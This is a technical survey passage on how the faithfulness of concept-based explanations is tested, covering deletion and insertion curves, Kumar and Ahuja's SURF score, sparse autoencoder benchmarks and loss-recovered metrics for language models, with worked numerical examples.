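A deletion test starts from a list of concepts ranked by importance. The researcher removes the top concept, runs the network and records either its accuracy or the class score, often called the logit. The researcher then repeats this down the list, removing one more concept each time. The area under the resulting curve summarises the test. A good ranking makes the accuracy or score fall early, so the area is small. An insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them back, most important first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

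Suppose a rabbit score of 10 is made up of 6 from fur, 3 from ears and 1 from grass. Deleting the concepts in that order gives scores of 10, 4, 1 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 7 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 10, out of a possible 30. Deleting them in the reverse order gives 10, 9, 6 and 0, with an area of 20. Inserting them in the correct order gives 0, 6, 9 and 10, also with an area of 20. When contributions add up like this, the insertion area is always 30 minus the deletion area for the same ranking, so the insertion test adds no information.

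Contributions do add up in this way if the split comes just before the network's last layer and the decoder is linear. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that four standard importance measures then give the best possible deletion and insertion curves. These include occlusion and the concept score multiplied by its derivative. The derivative alone, which TCAV uses, isn't guaranteed to do so, because it doesn't account for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers also removed concepts at random and calculated how closely the output tracked the importance of what they had removed. On a ResNet-50, this test and the deletion and insertion tests all gave better results for layers closer to the output.

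These tests compare rankings of concepts within a given set, so a set that omits most of what the model uses can still have an ideal deletion curve. When a test removes concepts by changing their scores, the curve starts from the output for the rebuilt activation, which may already be far from the model's own output. A deletion test can therefore supplement a reproduction score but not replace it.

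### Removing pixels, weights or concept scores

To test ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs from the 100 classes they had studied, cut each one into segments and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then removed or added the segments' pixels one concept at a time. With only the five most important concepts, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Without those five, it misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly.

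Removing parts of a photograph would make most classifiers less accurate, whatever those parts showed. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore removed concepts not only in order of importance, but also in random order and in reverse. Only the difference in accuracy between these orders is evidence for the ranking.

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) removed concepts from both the pixels and the network's weights. Their method, CDISCO, finds the directions along which activations vary most, as PCA does, and ranks them by combining activations with derivatives. It then splits any direction that responds to several unrelated things. For example, one direction for the "police van" class responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws.

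In the pixel test, Graziani and colleagues covered the pixels whose values for a concept were in the top 20%. Covering the first concept reduced accuracy by at least 80% in nearly 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and covering the first five did so in 962. But if each concept covers about a fifth of the pixels, five that do not overlap would cover the entire image. Graziani and colleagues point out that the altered images also differ from those the network was trained on, which may explain part of the drop.

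They therefore ran a second test inside the network. They removed a concept by zeroing the weights linked to the largest entries of its direction. For the first "lionfish" concept, these were 204 of 2,048 weights. They compared the result with zeroing random weights.

| | Original accuracy | Five concepts removed | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.920 | 0.785 | 0.89 |
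| Test images | 0.762 | 0.676 | 0.734 |

Removing the concepts lowered accuracy on the test images by 8.6 percentage points, while removing the random weights lowered it by 2.8 points. So about a third of the first drop could have come from damage to the network in general, and the rest is evidence that the concept directions mattered.

The effect is also much smaller than in the pixel test, although both tests removed the first five concepts from the same classifier. Covering the pixels may have destroyed much more than the concepts, or zeroing the weights may have left part of each concept in place. We can't tell which from these two results alone. Zeroing weights is also imprecise. Graziani and colleagues found that their concept directions did not line up with individual units, so the units they switched off probably carried parts of other concepts too.

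The third option is to change the concept scores directly. In the tests of CRAFT, Fel, Picard and colleagues set the score of the most important concept to zero, rebuilt the activation from the concept scores and passed it through the remaining layers. They recorded the change in the class score and continued down the ranking. On more than 100,000 images, ranking the concepts by Sobol indices gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than ranking them by TCAV scores. The same was true when they replaced NMF with PCA and other factorisations. Both rankings used the same concepts, so the comparison tests only the importance scores, not whether CRAFT's concepts are better than another method's.

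### When deletion and insertion disagree

A classifier might compute its "bedroom" score as the maximum of two concept scores, "bed" and "pillow". If both scores are 1 for a photograph, the output is 1. Deleting either concept leaves the output at 1 because the other score is still 1. If both scores start at 0, inserting either concept raises the output to 1.

Each concept has an importance of 0 if we measure the effect of deleting it alone, and 1 if we measure the effect of inserting it alone. The two importances therefore sum to 0 or 2, but the output is 1. The Shapley value averages each concept's contribution over both orders of insertion. It gives each concept ½, because the concept inserted first adds 1 and the other adds nothing.

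The full curves also conflict. Deleting the two concepts in turn gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0. The area under this curve is 1.5 out of a possible 2, which looks like a poor ranking because a good one should give a small area in a deletion test. Inserting them gives 0, 1 and 1, also with an area of 1.5, which looks like a good ranking because larger is better in an insertion test. Swapping the concepts in the ranking changes neither result, so the poor deletion score comes from how the model combines them rather than from a mistake in the ranking.

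If we add a third concept, "lamp", that never affects the output, single deletions give all three an importance of 0. They therefore cannot distinguish a concept the model doesn't use from one that has a substitute. Removing concepts in combination reveals the difference, because the output falls only when both "bed" and "pillow" are removed.

The pattern reverses if the output is the minimum of the two scores. Deleting either concept then reduces the output from 1 to 0, while inserting only one leaves it at 0. Deletion shows whether the model needs a concept when the others are present, and insertion shows whether the concept is enough without them. A single importance score cannot represent both kinds of reliance.

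### What else changes when a concept is removed

Kumar and Ahuja's first objection to deletion tests, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, is that nobody knows how to remove a concept completely without affecting the others. Researchers usually set some value to zero, but concept directions often overlap. Suppose the directions for "fur" and "ears" both have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, and an activation is 4 × fur + 2 × ears. Measured by inner products, the fur score is 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5 and the ears score is 4 × 0.5 + 2 = 4. Deleting the fur term leaves 2 × ears. The fur score is now 1, so some fur remains, and the ears score has halved to 2 even though the deletion targeted only fur.

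Zero may also be the wrong value for an absent concept. If a method subtracts the average activation before it looks for directions, as PCA normally does, a score of zero means an average amount of the concept. Removing pixels causes a similar problem, since a grey patch in the shape of a wheel still shows where the wheel was. Averaging the output over plausible values of the missing part would be more accurate, but Kumar and Ahuja note that these averages take a lot of computation.

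The second objection is that removing a concept can produce an image or activation unlike anything the network normally processes, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the concept. Training shapes a network's behaviour on realistic inputs and leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere. Kumar and Ahuja cite an experiment in which researchers altered a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. This hid the model's dependence on undesirable features from explanation methods that used such inputs.

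Rebuilding activations from concepts can make them unrealistic even before a concept is removed. Many networks set negative numbers in a layer to zero, so no real image produces a negative entry there, but a PCA reconstruction can contain one. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured the distance from rebuilt activations to the nearest real one. On a ResNet-50, it was 0.36 for PCA and 0.29 for both NMF and clustering. NMF activations stay non-negative when a concept's score is set to zero, but they can still combine the remaining concepts in ways that no photograph does.

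The size of both problems depends on how the researcher removes the concept and what they compare the result with. Kumar and Ahuja's conclusion that deletion tests are too unreliable to use is therefore stronger than the objections justify.

### More realistic removals

A grey patch alters an image drastically. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead uses inpainting, which fills the gap using the surrounding image. The results look more like ordinary photographs, so the network's response should be more informative. The paper leaves out the insertion test because that test starts with almost none of the image, and an inpainting algorithm would have to invent nearly all of it.

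Inpainting can change other concepts besides the one it removes. If the algorithm replaces a dog's head with grass, for example, it also increases the presence of the grass concept.

MCD represents a concept by a group of directions instead of a single one. Vielhaben and colleagues compared it with ACE, PCA and other variants on ten ImageNet classes. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed because some methods produce concepts that cover larger areas, which alone could make those methods do well.

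Even with this correction, a steep curve can be misleading, because the steepest decline comes from a single concept that covers the entire object, which gives no more information than an ordinary heatmap. PCA and a variant of MCD with perpendicular concepts came close to this case, with accuracy falling after the first concept was removed and then levelling off. Among the remaining methods, standard MCD had the steepest decline, but the comparison with ACE was uneven because MCD ranked concepts separately for each image, while ACE had only one ranking per class.

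HU-MCD, a later version of the method, masks the removed region so that the network runs almost as if the image had an irregular shape. This avoids inventing content to fill the region, but it requires changing the network's architecture.

Random controls, such as those used for CDISCO, subtract the damage done by a random removal from the damage done by removing the concept. This works only if the two removals are equally disruptive apart from the loss of the concept. Deleting a direction along which activations vary a lot may produce a more unusual activation than deleting random weights, even if the model makes little use of that direction.

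### Models whose outputs come from concepts

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) made concepts part of an image classifier's computation. They inserted a sparse autoencoder and passed only the activation rebuilt from its concept scores to the later layers, so the output depends only on those scores. As when ICE's surrogate replaces the original classifier, the explanation describes only the new model, whose ImageNet accuracy was up to 3% lower than the original's.

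The classifier consists of B-cos layers, a type of layer designed to make contributions easy to trace. Each unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where x is the unit's input, cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and B is a fixed number. For any given input, the cosine term is just a number, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The same holds for a whole stack of such layers, although the weights change with the input. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also removed the constant terms from the autoencoder. Each class score is then exactly the sum of the contributions of the concepts.

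Even when concept contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't show what happens when a concept is removed. Suppose a single unit has B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), where the two entries of x are concept scores. The cosine between w and x is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all of it from the first concept. But deleting the second concept changes x to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. A concept that contributes nothing can therefore still affect the output by changing the weight of another concept. A deletion test can reveal this, so it remains useful even when the sum is exact.

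Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran such a test on eight images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They ranked the same concepts by FaCT's contributions, by derivatives and by Sobol indices, and deleted them in each order. Because the concepts are shared between classes, they recorded overall accuracy as well as the top class's score. Deleting concepts in the order given by FaCT's contributions produced the steepest declines on both measures, for a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, and the advantage was largest in the earlier layers.

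The comparison was not entirely fair to Sobol indices, which may have done worse partly because the estimates were rough. Estimating them requires many random perturbations, and FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts in a layer, whereas CRAFT has a few per class. The FaCT paper therefore used only 4 sets of perturbations, compared with 32 in CRAFT, and even this took more than 32,000 runs per image.

Removing a single concept is less artificial in FaCT than in most models, because FaCT's autoencoder already sets all but 8 to 32 concepts to zero at each position. But in the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few concepts were removed. These concepts were active on every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. If so, removing them takes away something that is always present in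 normal operation, and the collapse reveals little about how the network recognises a particular object. When the researchers repeated the test with these concepts left in place, the sudden collapse disappeared, but ranking concepts by FaCT's contributions still produced steeper declines than the other two rankings.

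## Which faithfulness scores pass a test whose answer is known?

Kumar and Ahuja tested three faithfulness scores on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. Only SURF, their own score, ranked the explanations correctly. Researchers need such tests because nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, which leaves no right answer to check a score against.

Kumar and Ahuja list eight different evaluation procedures for seven methods and point out that earlier work did not compare the procedures with one another. A team that designs both a method and its test may unintentionally choose a test that suits the method.

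### One perfect explanation and two spoiled ones

No explanation can be more faithful than the model itself, so Kumar and Ahuja turned part of a model into an explanation. They retrained a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, and split it just before the last layer. The score for class i is then wᵢ · a + bᵢ, where a is the activation, wᵢ the weights for that class and bᵢ a constant. Dividing the weights by their length gives a direction vᵢ of length 1, so that

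wᵢ · a + bᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ × (vᵢ · a) + bᵢ

The perfect explanation has one concept per class, the direction vᵢ. The concept score is vᵢ · a, and the importance score is the length ‖wᵢ‖. Multiplying the two and adding the constant gives exactly the model's class score.

The researchers then made this explanation worse in two steps. First they replaced only the importance scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. Then they replaced the directions with random ones too. A sound faithfulness score should be perfect for the original explanation and get worse at each step.

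They compared SURF with the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues and the metric from ICE. Each of the three has its own surrogate. The table shows how often each surrogate's top class matched the model's. It also shows the probability error, which is 0 if the two sets of class probabilities match and 1 if they do not overlap.

| | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Random concepts and importance scores |
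|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: top-class agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE: top-class agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF: top-class agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Completeness: probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE: probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF: probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Random concepts scored far higher on completeness than the perfect explanation did. ICE's metric gave random importance scores the maximum score because its surrogate never uses them. The metric did detect the random directions, so it can still test the concept set alone, if someone tests the importance scores separately.

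SURF got worse at both steps, but the size of the random numbers may explain much of the first drop. With random importance scores, SURF's value for the correct class was off by 83% on average, and its probabilities were almost as wrong as with random concepts. This suggests that the random numbers were much smaller than the true importance scores, which shrinks all the class scores and spreads the probability evenly. In an earlier version of the experiment, Kumar and Ahuja used a differently trained ResNet-50, and the value for the correct class was off by only 43%. Top-class agreement still fell to 76.7% and the probability error rose to 0.380, so SURF also detects wrong importance scores when their size is closer to that of the true ones.

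Kumar and Ahuja left deletion tests out of the comparison, so the check does not show whether a deletion curve would have passed.

### How a trained decoder can hide a bad explanation

In this experiment, the decoder used to compute the completeness score had about a million parameters. When the concepts were random, it learned to predict the model's top class from their meaningless scores on 97.6% of the images. A reader given the same concepts and importance scores could not have done that, so the result measures the decoder's ability rather than the quality of the explanation. The decoder also reproduced little beyond the top class, since its class scores differed from the model's by 168 on average.

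Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same weakness in a related kind of system. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps the early layers of a trained network, computes concept scores from their activations and passes only those scores to a newly trained classifier. Researchers usually judge such a model by its accuracy, but Schmalwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, random concepts can reproduce the original network's predictions exactly.

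The proof assumes that all activations lie in a space of m dimensions, where m may be much smaller than the number of entries in the activation. Each activation can then be written as a = Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z contains m numbers. Let the rows of a matrix P be K random concept directions, with K at least m. The concept scores are

s = Pa = PUz

and a classifier can recover the activation as

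a = U(PU)⁺s

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by PU. The classifier then only has to apply the network's own last layer. If z is (2, 3), for example, two random concepts might have the scores 2z₁ + z₂ = 7 and z₁ − z₂ = −1. Neither score means anything to a person, but together they determine z.

Real activations may fit such a space only approximately. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore also tried random concepts on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts, and concepts from several established sources did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

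In another experiment, they replaced the trained classifier with a fixed rule. They used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew the true concepts and the correct rule for combining them into 36 classes. When the system had learned its concepts from images that looked very different, the trained classifier was still 100% accurate, but the correct rule applied to the same concept scores was right only 21% of the time. When an object detector had supplied the concept labels, the trained classifier was again 100% accurate, but the rule was right 4% of the time, barely better than guessing. The trained classifier had learned to compensate for concept scores that did not measure the concepts they were named after.

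Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" in a different sense, to describe concept scores that match the named concept in the images. But their result applies directly to completeness, because high accuracy is weak evidence about the concepts themselves if a researcher trains whatever comes after them.

The other surprising figure, 9% agreement for the perfect explanation, has a different cause. Yeh and colleagues give their decoder all the concept scores at once. Kumar and Ahuja instead applied one decoder D to each class separately, so the predicted score for class i was wᵢ · D(uᵢ) + bᵢ. Because the perfect explanation has one concept per class, D had to produce an activation of 2,048 entries from the single number uᵢ, with no input identifying the class.

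Even so, a perfect decoder should exist. It could return uᵢ × r, where r is a fixed vector chosen so that wᵢ · r = ‖wᵢ‖ for every class. This condition gives about a hundred equations with 2,048 unknowns, which have a solution if the weight vectors are linearly independent. The low score therefore seems to be a failure of training. Kumar and Ahuja trained for at most 100 passes through the data, starting with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for their optimiser. It is unclear why training worked so much better with random directions.

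If the decoder received all the scores together, as in the original method, the perfect explanation would contain everything needed to reproduce the class scores. So we can conclude from the 9% that a score with a trained decoder depends on how well the training goes, but not that completeness as Yeh and colleagues defined it would reject a perfect explanation. The 97.6% for random concepts is the more serious problem, because Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same effect with a different design.

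### SURF's surrogate and its two errors

SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness, has no decoder and nothing to train. It multiplies each concept score by its importance score and adds up the results:

predicted score for class i = αᵢ₁uᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂uᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖuᵢₖ

The u's are the concept scores for class i in one image, and the α's are their importance scores. In the randomisation check, Kumar and Ahuja also added the model's constant bᵢ.

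They argue that a surrogate represents the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation is very complicated, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached its output. In the check, SURF needed 200 arithmetic operations per image, compared with about 614,000 for ICE's surrogate and 205 million for the trained decoder. They also want the surrogate to use every part of the explanation, because errors in a part the surrogate ignores don't affect the score.

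SURF compares the surrogate with the model in two ways, each averaged over the test images:

- The class-score error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all classes, where yᵢ is the model's score for class i and ŷᵢ the surrogate's.
- The probability error is half the sum of |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ| over all classes, where pᵢ and p̂ᵢ are the probabilities computed from those scores.

Suppose a model has three classes and produces these outputs for one photograph:

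| | Model's class score | Surrogate's class score | Model's probability | Surrogate's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 4.49 | 4.31 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hare | 3.80 | 3.61 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Squirrel | 2.70 | 3.61 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Both give "rabbit" the highest probability, so top-class agreement is perfect. The probability error is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.15, so the surrogate has moved 15% of the probability to the wrong class. The class-score error is (0.18 + 0.19 + 0.91) / 3, or about 0.43. Both errors reflect that the surrogate makes "squirrel" far too likely, which matters to someone who wants to know how likely the model rated the other classes.

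Kumar and Ahuja use two error measures because each has a weakness. The probability error depends mostly on the top class, so it can be small even when the scores of unlikely classes are far off. The class-score error gives every class equal weight, so in a model with many classes the predicted class has little effect on it. It can also be large when nothing important is wrong. If the surrogate in the example added 5 to all three of its scores, the probabilities would stay the same but the class-score error would rise from 0.43 to 5.18.

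### Seven methods under the same score

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. The last row of the table repeats the fully random explanation from the check, which had one concept per class.

| Method | Class-score error | Probability error | Top-class agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
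| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

ICE matched the model's top class on 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.628. This can happen if the surrogate's class scores are too close together. For example, the model might give its top class a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 100 classes 0.001. A surrogate that gives the top class 0.272 and each of the others about 0.007 still picks the same class, but its probability error is 0.628.

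Four of the seven methods had a class-score error at least as large as the random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful to the model.

First, most of the methods find concepts for a class using only images of that class. SURF compares the scores of all classes on every image, so it also applies the "rabbit" concepts to photographs of trains, which they were never meant to describe. This is a fair test for someone who wants to know why the model preferred "rabbit" to "hare", because the answer involves both scores, but it is harsher than necessary if the goal is only to learn which parts of a rabbit the model responded to.

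The second reason is that most methods' importance scores are not designed to add up to the class score. CRAFT's Sobol indices, for example, always lie between 0 and 1. If a concept with a score of 2 adds 6 to the class score, SURF needs an importance score of 3, which no Sobol index can be. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja took the importance scores from the weights of the model's last layer, which is what SURF's formula requires. CRAFT's poor result therefore shows that a reader cannot calculate the model's outputs from its concepts and importance scores, but it does not show that the concepts are bad. Using ICE's metric alongside SURF would help to distinguish bad concepts from unsuitable importance scores, because a concept set that does well on ICE's metric and badly on SURF probably has unsuitable importance scores.

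The numbers also depend on the network. In the earlier version of Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, which used the other ResNet-50, MCD's probability error was 0.079, less than a fifth of the later figure, and ICE's was 0.438. SURF has no agreed threshold for calling an explanation faithful, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the verdict that they all fail.

The ranking can also change with the measure. On an older image classifier, VGG11, the sparse autoencoder had the lowest class-score and probability errors but agreed with the model's top class on only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. MCD did best on a network that predicts whether a face has attributes such as those in the CelebA photo collection. It matched 96.6% of the attributes, while the sparse autoencoder matched 81.9% and CDISCO and ConceptSHAP about half. On a network that estimates people's ages,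 the sparse autoencoder's explanation was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. For comparison, the network's own estimates were wrong by 5.14 years on average.

Adding concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, whose results then levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of SURF's errors. SURF adds every concept to the total, so an extra concept with the wrong importance score makes the prediction worse, whereas a trained decoder can learn to ignore an unhelpful concept.

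HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts. The HU-MCD paper had concluded from a deletion test that its method was more faithful in general. So which of two methods looks more faithful can depend on the score used.

These results come from ordinary test images. In the earlier version, Kumar and Ahuja also altered 100 images slightly to change the model's output as much as possible, and tested five methods without refitting their explanations. The class-score error rose for every method, by 0.34 to 0.73. An explanation that is fairly faithful on ordinary images may therefore be less faithful when someone is trying to fool the model.

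### What a good SURF score does not guarantee

SURF works only at the last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The computation from an earlier layer to the class scores is not linear, so a weighted sum of concepts usually cannot reproduce it. Explaining how the network detects fur will often require those earlier layers, which Kumar and Ahuja leave to future work.

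SURF's formula is also a weighted sum, like the layer it tests, so it had to give a perfect score to the perfect explanation, which consisted of that layer's weights. A rule-based explanation, such as "rabbit if there is fur and long ears", could describe the model's behaviour well and still score badly, because a weighted sum cannot express "and". Passing the randomisation check is a minimum requirement for a faithfulness score. It shows that SURF can distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one, but not that it correctly ranks two imperfect ones, which is what the benchmark uses it for.

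SURF also does not measure whether people can understand an explanation, and a reader would learn nothing about ears or fur from the perfect explanation. Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF alongside a separate test of whether people understand the concepts.

### Known answers for sparse autoencoders

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders in language models. Nobody knows which directions a real language model uses, so Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 sparse autoencoders on these activations and calculated how well each had recovered the true directions. A good score should be higher for autoencoders that recovered them better. He also included a perfect autoencoder and three deliberately damaged ones.

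Two of the scores failed, both kinds of deletion test. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men. It removes the autoencoder's directions most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. When it removed many directions, better autoencoders tended to score lower.

Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the directions that matter most to one classifier, such as one that detects a certain profession, and measures whether that classifier's performance drops more than that of others. On a real language model, both scores fell during training when 500 directions were removed, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Targeted Probe Perturbation was also very noisy. With 50 directions removed, it averaged 0.094 over five runs on the same autoencoder, and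 Chanin calculated that two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 to show a real difference.

The most reliable score comes from training simple classifiers on a few of the autoencoder's directions, using 113 labelled datasets. A difference of 0.004 to 0.008 was enough to tell two runs apart. But this score measures whether the directions match properties that people have labelled, not whether they reproduce the model's outputs.

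*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested scores that do concern the outputs. It compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had one part fixed at random values and only the rest trained. When the rebuilt activations replaced the originals, the partly random versions disturbed the language model's predictions only modestly more than the ordinary ones did. A version whose random directions could move slightly did about as well as the ordinary autoencoders, and sometimes better. This resembles the problem with completeness, since the trained part may compensate for the random one. But the right answer is less certain here than in Chanin's test, because a partly random autoencoder might really be almost as good as a fully trained one.

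### Reliability and validity when the answer is unknown

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied measurement theory rather than constructing explanations of known quality. Psychologists use this theory to evaluate questionnaires and tests of things they can't observe directly. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

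Their faithfulness measures change one concept in a language model's activation and record how much the output changes. One way to do this is to remove the concept with the smallest possible change to the activation h. If v is the concept direction and the concept score is v · h, the new activation is

h′ = h − [(v · h) / (v · v)] v

This always reduces the concept score to exactly zero, which solves part of the problem of incomplete deletion. In the earlier example, the directions "fur" and "ears" have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, and the activation is 4 × fur + 2 × ears. The fur score is 5, so the formula subtracts 5 × fur and leaves −1 × fur + 2 × ears. The fur score is now −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. But the ears score has dropped from 4 to 1.5, so removing one concept completely still changes the other's score.

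The second kind of change adds a tiny amount of the concept, which is equivalent to taking a derivative. Li and colleagues combined each kind of change with four ways to measure its effect: the change in the model's prediction loss, in its score for the correct next word, in its score for the word it predicted, or in all its probabilities at once. They left out one combination because it took too much computation, leaving seven measures.

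To measure comprehensibility, which they call readability, they collected the words on which a concept is most active and the surrounding words that contribute most to that activity, then calculated how similar in meaning these words are. A concept that responds to "north", "west" and "eastern" gets a high score, while one that responds to "gap", "maybe" and "True" gets a low one. They did the same for the words that become most likely when the concept is strongly active. They also tested an existing measure in which GPT-4 writes a description of a concept and then uses it to predict where the concept is active.

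The main experiment used 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half were single units of the network and half came from a sparse autoencoder. Li and colleagues required a reliability of at least 0.9, both when they repeated a measurement and when they compared different parts of the data. Four measures failed:

- The GPT-4 measure gave different results when repeated.
- The derivative of the prediction loss varied too much between parts of the data.
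- Two readability measures based on how often words occur together had the same problem.

Six faithfulness measures passed: all four that remove the concept, and the two that are derivatives of a word's score. Four readability measures, all based on similarity of meaning, also passed.

Li and colleagues checked the validity of the readability measures against people's judgements. Three people rated each concept from 1 to 5 and agreed fairly well. The best automatic measure compares the angles between vectors that represent the words' meanings. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.68 for the words that activate a concept and 0.75 for the words that the concept makes more likely. The GPT-4 measure reached 0.70 for the words that activate a concept, so it was about as valid there despite being less reliable. It cost around a dollar per concept.

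No such reference exists for faithfulness, so Li and colleagues checked whether the faithfulness measures agreed with one another. Their rank correlations averaged about 0.5 but varied a lot. Two of the measures, the change in prediction loss after removing a concept and the derivative of the predicted word's score, had a correlation of only 0.13. The first of these correlated more strongly, at 0.27, with one of the readability measures. Measures of the same property should agree more than measures of different properties, so these two faithfulness measures probably capture different things.

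Even perfect agreement among the six surviving measures would not show that they measure faithfulness, because they all change the activation and could share the same errors. They also measure how much a concept affects the output, not how accurately an explanation describes the model, so a concept that hardly matters gets a low score even when the explanation correctly says it hardly matters. A researcher can use these measures to find influential concepts, but would need something like SURF to test whether the whole explanation reproduces the model's outputs.

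The correlations between faithfulness and readability measures ranged from 0 to 0.3. In this small model, then, how strongly a concept affects the output only weakly predicts whether people will understand it.

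## How is reproduction tested in large language models?

To test a sparse autoencoder on a language model, researchers replace one of the model's activations with the version rebuilt from the concept scores and measure how much worse the model then predicts the next word. In tests from 2026, the loss in predictive ability ranged from slight to almost total, depending on the model and the layer. Even a slight loss doesn't show which concepts the model uses, because autoencoders with different concepts can preserve its predictions about equally well.

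### Swapping in a rebuilt activation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes an activation at every layer, and after the last layer it gives a probability to every token that could come next. A sparse autoencoder attached to one layer turns the activation x into concept scores f and then back into an activation x̂:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

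The autoencoder learns W, b, c and the directions d. Researchers call these directions features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only features with a positive score are active. During training, a penalty on active features keeps their number small.

The model's remaining layers then run on x̂ instead of x, as in ICE's surrogate for image classifiers.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used two measures to evaluate autoencoders for Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations:

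variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. The result is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that does no better than always returning the average. The measure is a form of reconstruction error, so it does not involve the later layers.

Added loss measures how much worse a language model's predictions become when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. The model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. If the model gives the right token a probability of 5%, its loss on that token is 3.0 nats. If the rebuilt activation lowers that probability to 4.1%, the loss rises to 3.2 nats, so the added loss is 0.2 nats.

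Like the completeness score, added loss can miss changes in the predictions, because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "Paris", the model might give "Paris" 50% and "London" 40%. With the rebuilt activation, it might give "Paris" 50% and "Tuesday" 40%. The added loss is then zero even though the predictions differ. The KL divergence detects such changes by averaging log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, weighted by p, where p is a token's original probability and q its new one. Researchers also report top-class agreement, which here measures how often the most likely next token stays the same.

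### Why 97% can be a poor result

Many papers convert the added loss into a percentage called loss recovered. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which compares the autoencoder with a model whose activation has been set to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeroed activation − loss with rebuilt activation) / (loss with zeroed activation − original loss)

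If the loss is 3.0 nats with the original activation, 3.2 with the rebuilt activation and 10.0 with the activation set to zero, the autoencoder recovers (10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 97% of the loss.

The percentage is high mostly because setting the activation to zero gives such a high loss, 10.0. Autoencoders often work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, so setting it to zero deletes nearly everything the model has computed about the text so far. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a similar loss, 10.8 nats. Almost any reconstruction scores well against such a weak baseline. If the rebuilt activation raised the loss to 5.0, the score would still be 71%, although the model would typically give the right token only about a seventh of its original probability. A model that predicts from word frequencies alone would be a more demanding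 baseline. If its loss were 7.0, the same reconstruction would score 50%.

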